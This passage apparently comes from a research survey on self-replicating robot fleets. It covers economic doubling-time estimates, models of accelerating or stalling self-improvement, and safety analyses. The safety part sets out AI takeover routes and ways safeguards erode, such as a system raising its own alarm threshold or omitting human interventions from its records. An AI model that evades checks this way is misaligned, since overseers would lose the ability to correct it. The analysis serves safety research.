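To make 100 dollars of machinery a year, this economy needs 60 dollars of equipment in its machine factories and 80 dollars in its steelworks, a total of 140 dollars. If it installs all the new machinery in the same proportions, its equipment grows at a rate of 100/140, or 0.71 a year, and doubles in about a year. The economy can't grow faster by putting all the new machinery into machine factories, because they would run out of steel. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, 14 dollars of the new machinery replaces it, and the doubling time rises to 1.1 years.

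With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry. $A$ gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $K$ the equipment it needs for each dollar of output. The growth rate is $g$. The equation says that all output goes into production, replacement or expansion. Only one set of proportions between the industries allows the whole economy to keep growing at the highest possible $g$. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine described earlier, worked out how to calculate this maximum.

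*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds robots and computing to the table in place of workers. In its central case, a robot body costs 30,000 dollars. The growth rates in the series imply these doubling times as Binder adds each cost to the ones before:

| Cost added to the calculation | Doubling time with plants run as today | Doubling time with plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
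| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining and replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, under a standard model of saving | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's August 2026 article summarises the result as a doubling about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Data from 18 wealthy countries give rates broadly similar to those for the United States.

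This calculation treats a whole industrial economy as the collective and assumes full closure. Robots make up only about 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery make up more than a third, so a robot's payback time is a poor guide to the doubling time. By Binder's figures, a robot would earn back its price in about six weeks, but the economy would take about a year to double because it also has to build everything else. The article plays down the effect of a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing, but in the technical series that increase raises the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5 with plants running day and night.

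Known production methods might allow faster growth. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Companies later bought more machinery to save on wages, which would no longer be worthwhile if robot labour were cheap. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers choose among old and new methods and remove things only human workers need, such as offices. This estimate is more speculative because it combines several uncertain adjustments and assumes that old methods would work well with robots.

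### Starting from today's economy

Those figures describe an economy that already makes goods in the best proportions for growth. The present US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so it would first have to shift production toward machinery. In Binder's model of this transition, energy output takes four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long.

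The initial investment could be small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of the economy's output into a fully automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes.

In the transition model, more than 20 million robots are in use by about the fourth year. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI analysis that found production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged. Companies shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. To reach even 5 million a year four years later, production would have to double every seven or eight months. According to Binder, the same analysis found that more mature kinds of robot had doubled more slowly, every 10 to 16 months.

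### Chips, construction, energy and regulation

Advanced chips are perhaps the most serious supply problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that chip production might be too complex, and its equipment too slow to make, to double every year, however much investors spent. An input-output table can easily miss this problem because it assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output.

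Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long waits by expanding the chip industry. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and run chip factories, and the new chips help to train AI that designs better robots. This loop would eventually relieve the shortage, but the robots would need chips before they could start it.

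The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is also very uncertain. Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder concedes that growth could be considerably slower if the requirement were a thousand times higher, but expects the cost to fall quickly.

Construction time has a larger effect when growth is fast. If equipment starts work only after a delay of $\tau$ years, then

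$$g = a e^{-g\tau}$$

where $a$ is the growth rate without the delay. The equipment starting work today was ordered when the economy was smaller, so there is less of it. Suppose an economy would double every year without delays. With a two-year delay, it doubles every two years. Equipment that was twice as productive would then cut the doubling time only to about 1.4 years, instead of halving it. Upgrades therefore speed up growth less when factories take a long time to build.

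Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder suggests that robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. The average delay between using materials and finishing the factory would be about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. Even if the average delay for buildings were two years, and nothing else caused delays, the economy would double in about 1.4 years instead of 0.9.

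Energy slows growth more than metals do. A fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar or nuclear power would double about every 1.5 years. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was far too little after a reader objected.

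Binder later designed a solar power system that could grow much faster. Today's panels last about 25 years, which is wasteful in an economy that will soon be many times larger. Thin panels built to last one year need far less material, and on paper the whole system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. But nobody has built this design, and it depends on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make at scale. Binder also concedes that robots, vehicles and chips might then limit growth more than energy does, and that these limits are harder to calculate.

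Regulation could delay all of this. Binder's fastest cases assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits, but a country that wanted to slow construction would have no reason to allow that. Binder mainly replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so countries that refused it would fall behind the others economically and militarily. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, low-growth restraint is unstable, and roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is a reasonable argument against permanent restraint by a few countries but a weaker one against delay, because the countries that control scarce supplies such as chip-making equipment could slow the others down too.

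### What the critics dispute

The best-known sceptical estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT. Binder cites Acemoglu's 2024 work as an example of the view that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's article also criticises a Nobel laureate's estimate, apparently Acemoglu's, that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years. It objects that the estimate essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade, when it has already surpassed them.

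Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. A forecast for AI that does some office tasks can't refute a calculation about AI that does all work, and the calculation doesn't show that such AI will arrive. A reader who reposted the interview in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

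A different criticism applies even if the premise holds. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. A billion expert AIs might still need years to develop a machine if each version took months to build and test. The group proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating the time and resources the AI would need to develop it.

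This criticism most weakens Forethought's estimate of the maximum speed. Fruit flies show that something physical can double in days, but they don't show how long it would take to design a machine that doubles that fast and can also build a modern economy. Epoch AI considers such analogies weak evidence. It could think of only one public work that followed its own approach, Binder's on energy. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of a robot hand or a chip factory, which are among the hardest parts of a robot economy to reproduce.

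Binder's estimate of annual doubling largely avoids the problem because it assumes production methods that already exist. It still requires robots that can do the work of the people who now run those methods, and Epoch AI wants research on questions like how hard such robots would be to develop.

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy so many goods. Binder's article estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double three or four times before demand for familiar goods limited growth. Further growth would depend on new wants or on governments and companies competing for power.

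### If AI can do only part of the work

Suppose robots can do 19 of every 20 industrial tasks, and people still have to do the last one. Binder argues that the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people. If people still had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, or just over two doublings. Once it reached that limit, output could grow only as fast as the workforce, unless robots learned more of the remaining tasks.

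Moving people between jobs may be harder than this suggests. If the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines, a former lorry driver might need years of training. The shortage would then appear long before production had grown 20-fold. But jobs such as babysitting wouldn't hold back industry, even if robots never learned to do them.

AI might also master cognitive work well before robots become dexterous. Forethought expects a period in which AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. This would be a one-time gain without a feedback loop, because factories still couldn't make more workers. The estimate for firms is also hard to reconcile with Binder's much smaller figure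 for what better management could achieve in a typical plant.

Current shortages suggest what would limit a partly automated economy. OODA Loop's *Constraints to Growth Across Exponential Technologies*, an analysis based on reports from a Washington think tank, identifies grid capacity and skilled tradespeople as the hardest limits on building AI infrastructure in the United States. Robots that could assemble other robots but couldn't install power lines would worsen the shortage of electricians.

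Annual doubling therefore wouldn't happen if the premise were only partly met, except perhaps for a few years. Two weaker conclusions would still hold. Cheap, capable robots could greatly expand production without further improvement in their design, until there were too few people to do the work robots couldn't. Making the robots would probably be a smaller problem than building the power stations, factories and chip plants they need.

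## Growth models of whether upgrading speeds up or stalls

How fast robots improve is a separate question from how fast they multiply. Upgrading accelerates if each gain takes less time than the last, as when a fleet doubles its robots' capability in 12 months, then in 10, then in 9. It stalls if each gain takes longer, as when the doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months, although the robots still improve.

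The definition concerns calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate when each gain needs more work than the last, because the amount of work that people and machines can do may grow even faster.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists often use a model of research that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For a robot collective, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

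where $A$ is capability, $E$ is research effort and $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well effort adds up. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the speed by only about half, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $cA^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. If a fixed number of engineers do the research, this rate falls as capability rises, and progress stalls. If the robots do the research themselves, effort can grow with capability. Setting $E = A$ turns the growth rate into

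$$cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

which rises with $A$ when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Progress then accelerates. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling of capability takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1.

Researchers often quote the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, called $r$ or the return to research. It is the number of times capability doubles when the total effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates when $r$ exceeds 1, and in this example $r$ is 1.5.

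Ord (2026) derives the same condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and warns against taking the model literally. In the example, the doubling times shorten so quickly that capability would become infinite in less than eight years. Ord expects any real process to depart from the equation before then. The model can still show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down over some period.

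It is also unclear what $A$ should measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the standard models measure research in units of efficiency, and so don't distinguish between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing work that was previously impossible. For example, a fleet might run a hundred copies of a design program that doesn't account for how rubber wears, and still not get a better gripper pad.

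### Physical trials as a second input

Thinking alone cannot upgrade a robot, because the fleet also has to try things. One way to include this is to make research effort a mixture of capability and physical trials, $T$:

$$E = A^{a}\,T^{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of thinking, between 0 and 1. If the number of trials per day stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{a\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only if $a\lambda > \beta$, a stricter condition than $\lambda > \beta$.

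That can reverse the result. With the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as before, and thinking and trials weighted equally ($a = 0.5$), $a\lambda$ is 0.3, which is below $\beta$ at 0.4. Each doubling now takes 7% longer than the last. The difficulty of ideas is unchanged, so the loop slows only because the fleet can't run more trials.

More robots can run more trials. If $T$ grows in proportion to $A$, the original condition applies and the loop accelerates again. In the example, trials could grow more slowly than that, as long as a tenfold rise in capability brought more than about 2.2 times as many.

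Growth in the number of robots doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose the fleet doubles every year, however capable its robots are. In the example, capability would eventually settle into doubling every four months. For the acceleration to last, upgrades must also make the fleet grow faster, perhaps by making robots cheaper to build.

According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), economic models in which research drives growth generally produce explosive growth once an economy can reinvest its output in more labour, which robots would make possible. Trammell and Korinek conclude that self-replicating machines would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

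The formula for $E$ may overstate how much thinking helps, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of trials. If every new finger needs a certain number of real lifts, extra thinking eventually achieves nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI research, where experiments need computing power. Whether a scarce input stops progress depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, and nobody has a good estimate of that for robots.

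### How long one upgrade takes

Suppose the warehouse fleet takes 1 day to diagnose why it drops bags, 2 to design a new finger, 30 to get it built and 20 to test it, for a cycle of 53 days. If the fleet's AI thinks ten times faster, diagnosis and design shrink from 3 days to 0.3, and the cycle still takes 50.3 days. Even if diagnosis and design took no time, the cycle would take 50 days. Halving the building time would save 15 days.

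A new grip program requires no new hardware. If diagnosing the problem took 1 day, writing the program 2 and testing it 1, AI that thought ten times faster would speed up the first two steps and cut the cycle from 4 days to 1.3, about a third as long. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a fleet's software upgrades much faster while barely affecting its hardware upgrades.

Ord calls the length of one upgrade cycle the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it. If each cycle raises capability by 10% and no cycle can take less than 50 days, capability keeps doubling about once a year. Acceleration would then require each cycle to bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is likely. On this view, automation would speed up progress while it shortened the cycle, then growth would continue at a fast but steady rate and finally level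 off.

The fleet could overlap its upgrades by starting a new finger every day. It would try more designs, but would have to choose about 50 of them before learning how the first had performed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this delay matters. However much research a system does, a small extra gain in capability can grow by at most a factor of $R$ in each cycle. In the model above, $R$ is $\lambda/\beta$ when effort equals capability. With $R = 1.5$ and a 53-day cycle, the extra gain needs at least 91 days to double. Thinking ten times faster reduces that minimum only to 86 days.

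### How many trials one upgrade needs

Testing also gets harder as robots get better. If the old version succeeds in a share $p_1$ of trials and the new one in a share $p_2$, the number of trials that each version needs is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The factor 7.85 comes from two common standards, 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The table assumes that each robot makes 60 attempts a day.

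| Success rate, old and new | Failures removed | Trials per version | Days for one robot to test both | Days for 200 robots to test both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 20% | 390 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 90% and 91% | 10% | 13,500 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 90% and 92% | 20% | 3,200 | 107 | 0.5 |
| 99% and 99.2% | 20% | 35,000 | 1,167 | 5.8 |

Confirming that an upgrade removes a fifth of failures takes 390 trials per version when robots fail half the time, and 35,000 when they fail once in a hundred attempts. Progress can therefore slow as robots become more reliable, even if good ideas are as easy to find as before, because each idea takes longer to test.

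Running these trials in parallel works only if the robots are alike. Suppose wear and calibration typically put a robot's success rate 5 percentage points above or below the fleet's average. If 100 robots use the old version and 100 use the new one, the two groups will typically differ by about 0.7 points for that reason alone, however many lifts they make. That difference could easily hide a one-point gain. The fleet can largely avoid this problem by having every robot try both versions, which is simple for a program but requires changing fingers for a hardware upgrade.

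### Measured returns to research

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Chip research still has a higher estimated return than research across the US economy. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculate that chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by only 7% a year, so $\beta$ was 0.2. Assuming that $\lambda$ is 1, they get a return to research of 5. For the US economy as a whole, $\beta$ was 3.4 and the return was only about 0.3.

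*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates for software, mostly of how much less computing a program needs for the same result. The table puts Bloom and colleagues' estimates on the same scale.

| Field | Return to research, $r$ |
|---|---|
| Corn, soybean and wheat yields | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| US economy | 0.3 |
| Individual firms | 0.6 to 1.1 |
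| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| General problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | 5 |

None of these figures is for robots. A robot combines software and chips, which have high returns, with motors, bearings and gearboxes, whose returns may be closer to those of ordinary industry. The parts that improve more slowly could limit how fast the whole robot improves.

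In ENPIRE, coding agents worked about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast with eight robots as with one, which suggests a $\lambda$ of about 0.4. If that held for whole fleets, upgrading would accelerate only with $\beta$ below 0.4, even with no shortage of trials. The experiment lasted only hours, too short to show how quickly ideas get harder to find, so $\beta$ remains unknown.

The estimates are uncertain even for software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the range of uncertainty includes 1. It also describes the data on both effort and results as very imperfect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses more confidence that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.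 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that its range is 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop for AI research. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at about 9% from early 2025 to mid-2026. This relies on engineers' own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They think the effect is getting stronger, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

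### Three loops with different delays

Forethought divides the automation of AI progress into three loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips. The table gives rough estimates of each loop's chance of accelerating by itself, and of how much it could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

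| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt new methods and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The returns of the loops add up, so two loops with returns of 0.6 each could accelerate together even though neither could alone. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. It assumes for these estimates that AI and robots have taken over all the relevant work, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

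The feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the slowest. Forethought describes three scenarios. In the first, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration on their own, so progress speeds up only as automated industry expands. In the second, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and physical production catches up later. In the third, a larger jump in software shortens the delays in the other two loops, so physical growth is fast from the start.

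A robot collective can have its own versions of these loops by rewriting its grip program, designing a better finger, or building more robots. The chip-production estimate is the closest match for building more robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, which gives a return of 1, and that any improvement in robot technology would raise the return above 1. Scarce materials could lower it, though they note that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument for acceleration therefore depends on the robots upgrading themselves at least a little, or on people upgrading them.

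The percentages are judgements informed by limited data. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related Forethought paper, objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they were.

A more formal analysis also finds that feedback loops reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include the money that higher output provides for further research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research makes growth infinite within six years. As with Ord's equation, the date matters less than the finding that, under their assumptions, adding modest automation outside software can make growth explosive.

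### The case for acceleration

Better simulators could remove many of the slow physical steps. Suppose only one in five new fingers passes its physical test. At 53 days per attempt, the warehouse fleet would need 265 days on average to find a good one. If a simulator rejected enough bad designs that half of the rest passed, the average would fall to 106 days. Improvements in software would then speed up hardware too. But even with a perfect simulator, each successful finger would still take one 53-day cycle, and the fleet would need real trials to keep the simulator accurate.

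Shared learning could make a group's progress accelerate even when no member's progress would accelerate alone. Burtsev shows this for research organisations, and it applies equally to robot fleets. Suppose an extra unit of progress in one fleet later produces 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.4 in a second fleet, and vice versa. Each fleet's gains would die out in isolation because 0.7 is below 1, but with sharing each unit produces 1.1 in total, so the gains grow. The 0.4 is optimistic if the fleets' robots have different bodies, since a grip program for flat fingers may be useless to a robot with suction cups.

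AI design skill might grow with experience, as the design system with a library of written lessons suggests. A skilled designer would barely shorten the cycle by working faster, but it could choose designs that are quicker to make. If the new finger took 1 day to print instead of 30 to build, the cycle would fall from 53 days to 24. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about software. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so slow experiments needn't hold progress at a fixed pace. The argument is weaker for machinery, because a better algorithm can't make glue set faster or metal parts arrive sooner.

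### The case for stalling

Adding robots does not shorten the time needed to test for wear, as with the rubber pad that must last six months. A test machine can avoid part of that wait. At 60 parcels a day, a gripper closes about 11,000 times in six months, and a machine that closed it every ten seconds would finish in 30 hours. But this quick test would miss problems that develop with time, such as rubber hardening and dust collecting in joints. A fleet that relied on it alone could install 200 pairs of pads that all cracked in the fifth month.

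Many other steps have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. The standard model leaves out this constraint, since it assumes that enough effort can produce any speed of progress.

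Trammell answers that the ability to divide up work can itself improve. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Nobody knows which of three cases applies to robots. If this ability grows as fast as the research effort, the standard model's result holds. If it grows more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

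The possible improvements may also run out. A motor that already turns 90% of its electricity into motion can gain at most another 11% in output from the same electricity. Burtsev's model includes such a limit, and an accelerating loop slows as it approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for similar reasons. They expect rapid progress on whatever AI can easily improve, until the neglected parts hold back the whole system.

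The usual reply is that a new kind of design can create new room for improvement. A fleet that has perfected flat fingers could switch to suction cups and find easy gains again. But switching would make some of its experience obsolete, including its trained grip programs and much of its data on wear. Whether upgrading sped up would depend on how often the fleet found such designs and how much it had to relearn each time.

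Experiments could replace some of these guesses. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much faster the larger groups progress. Researchers could estimate $\lambda$ for robots by giving fleets of 10, 50 and 200 the same set of failures to fix. They could then estimate $\beta$ by continuing through many rounds of upgrades, with effort and trials held constant, and measuring how quickly further gains became harder.

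## Safety analyses of robots that change themselves

A robot collective could become dangerous even if its upgrading never accelerated. Some arguments that robots could cause a catastrophe depend on the robots multiplying quickly, and one depends only on their copying themselves with small variations. Safeguards could also stop working as the robots change, which is a more ordinary danger that could arise in a single warehouse.

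### Routes to catastrophe

Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that faster industrial growth could bring an AI takeover sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They give this argument in one sentence and don't spell out its steps. It seems to need three premises:

1. AI systems run the robots, factories and power stations.
2. This infrastructure can repair and expand itself without human work.
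3. The AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, and people fail to correct them in time.

An AI system that harmed the people who maintain power lines and make chips would soon run short of electricity and computers. If robots did that work, people could no longer restrain the system by refusing to do it. Replacing those workers entirely would require almost complete closure, meaning that robots produced nearly everything they needed, and no robots are close to that. Whether an AI system would act against people is a separate question, since a fully automated economy might obey its owners.

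Obedient robots could be dangerous too. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Automated industry could provide the revenue and weapons instead. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". A company that owned enough automated industry might gain similar independence, though it would also have to escape its government's control. Oil wealth tempts rulers to ignore their people but doesn't guarantee that they will, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Binder also says that the outcome isn't inevitable.

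A population of robots could also drift away from its purpose. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the goals and reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody controls either. In an ecosystem, the variants that leave the most copies spread, whether or not they are useful.

Suppose 1,000 robots on a remote site mine ore and build copies of themselves. Of these, 999 balance the two tasks so that their number doubles every year. The other robot has a programming error that makes it skip the mining, so it and its descendants double in number every six months. If materials last, they will outnumber all the others combined after ten years.

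In *Robot Evolution*, Ágoston Eiben and three colleagues argue that animal-level intelligence could be enough for robots that change themselves to do significant harm, because many simple robots could cooperate as ants and wasps do. A growing population might use up local energy and materials, or robots might evolve to cut up car tyres for the rubber. Eiben and colleagues also describe a gentler danger, in which robots become so much more capable than people that they end up arranging people's lives.

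| Route | Does it need fast multiplication? | Does it need recursive self-improvement? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI no longer needs people | Yes, with almost complete closure | No | AI with conflicting aims |
| Rulers no longer need citizens | Yes | No | Robots that obey the rulers |
| Robots drift from their purpose | No, but it speeds up the drift | No | Copying with variation, outside human control |
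| Robots end up running people's lives | No | Probably, unless people supply the improvements | People who hand over decisions |

Recursive self-improvement could make every route more dangerous by leaving people less time to respond. But Binder's argument and the estimates that an automated economy could double about once a year both explicitly assume that it doesn't happen. Evidence that upgrading would stall is therefore only partly reassuring.

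### What the sceptics argue

In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, the roboticist Fumiya Iida explained why the Cambridge mother robot and its successors would not take over the world. The mother robot's children were too simple to become mothers. He added that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand why each piece works, so evolving robots "will always be" within human control.

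The point about the children still largely holds in 2026, since none of the robot-built copies described earlier has reproduced. Iida expected this limit to disappear eventually, so the reassurance it offers may be temporary.

The argument that these robots are safe because people understand them is weaker than it was. Many robots now run on learned weights that nobody can read, and coding agents have rewritten robots' training code. Even Yang and Xu's arm, whose rules were readable text, touched the table because of a finger part that no tool measured. Iida praised the mother robot for producing designs that engineers would have been unlikely to consider. Such designs make it harder to promise that the robots will always behave as expected. A better reason not to worry today is that robots still depend on people for motors, batteries and chips.

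In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects more generally that people decide which AI systems to keep and mostly choose obedient ones, much as farmers breed tame animals. Chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Selection would favour selfish systems only if they could reproduce without human supervision. Boudry thinks this may well happen one day, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world.

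In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong. People have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a robot completes 3,000 independent trials without an accident, its builders can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect controls favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point for systems that have already escaped.

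This dispute is about AI in general. Robots' bodies are easier to contain than software, because building a body takes parts, while copying a program takes only a computer. But a controller can spread through an existing fleet without new bodies, as one did within minutes in the Teraflop Swarm. That was breeding in Boudry's sense, because people had written the scoring rule, but a faulty rule could have spread a harmful controller just as fast.

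### Why safeguards stop working

Engineers tune safeguards to a particular robot, so an upgrade can make a safeguard useless without altering it. Suppose the warehouse limits each grip to 20 newtons, which is safe for flat fingers that press on 8 square centimetres of a parcel. The robots then fit themselves with narrow fingers that press on 2 square centimetres. At the same 20-newton limit, the pressure is four times as high, and the robots start crushing boxes.

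A new policy can cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that retraining can change both the situations the robot encounters and the internal activity that a failure detector such as SAFE monitors, so the detector needs recalibrating on the new policy.

Wear can undermine safety checks even if nobody upgrades anything. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of software agents, which found that self-made changes can erode safety in four ways, through the agent's model, memory, tools or workflow. For robots, they add a fifth, a body that no longer matches the software's record of it. This mismatch can affect every other check, because simulated tests rely on that record. If worn brakes make an arm stop 2 cm later than the simulator predicts, a new program may pass a test that the real arm would fail.

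A system that judges its own changes may also lower its standard gradually. Suppose the warehouse's verifying part accepts any new grip program that crushes at most 10% more parcels than the last one. After ten steps the fleet could be crushing 2.6 times as many parcels, and after 25 almost 11 times as many, even though each step seems harmless. A fixed limit on crushed parcels would prevent this.

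Zhou and colleagues describe less obvious ways safety standards can weaken. A system might raise its alarm threshold to avoid interruptions. Its records might omit interventions by a person or a safety filter, which would make an unsafe program look safe. If one model both proposes actions and judges their safety, the same error can affect the proposal and the judgment.

### Whether robots that keep their skills stay safe

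In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether robots that remember their old skills also remember how to use them safely. Two of their robots, a "half-cheetah" and a many-legged "ant", had to stay below a speed limit while they repeatedly lost and regained limbs. The third, an arm, did jobs such as turning a tap and pressing a button without tipping over a coffee mug.

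The table compares four learning methods. Lower scores are better for forgetting and violations.

| Method | Ant: forgetting | Ant: violations | Arm: task success | Arm: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| Protects old skills | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Limits violations | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Protects old skills and penalises violations | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

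Protecting old skills reduced forgetting but did not reduce violations for either robot. The violation scores varied so much, especially for the arm, that the apparent increases could be due to chance. Coursey and colleagues also gave more protection to the parts of the policy associated with safe behaviour, but this didn't prevent violations either.

Even with the method that limited violations, the arm's violations jumped when it switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when it later returned to the button. A fleet that tests only the finished policy would miss such a spike, because the harm happens while the robot is still adapting.

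Combining both kinds of protection worked well for the ant, but the arm then completed only 14% of its tasks. With another safety method, the arm committed even fewer violations, probably because it did almost nothing; it completed only 1% of its tasks.

The experiment was easier than real work in two respects. Coursey and colleagues gave the learning methods the timing of each task change, and they required the robots to stay within the safety limits only on average. A warehouse robot might not detect that its pads had worn down, and it could injure someone even if it stayed within the limits on average.

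### How small risks add up

Even if every upgrade is almost certainly safe, a long series of them may not be. Zhou and colleagues express this with the union bound, a standard result in probability. If the chance of a safety violation in round $k$ is at most $\delta_k$, then over $K$ rounds

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

If the risk is 0.1% in each round, the upper bound on the total risk is 10% after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds it is 100%, which is uninformative.

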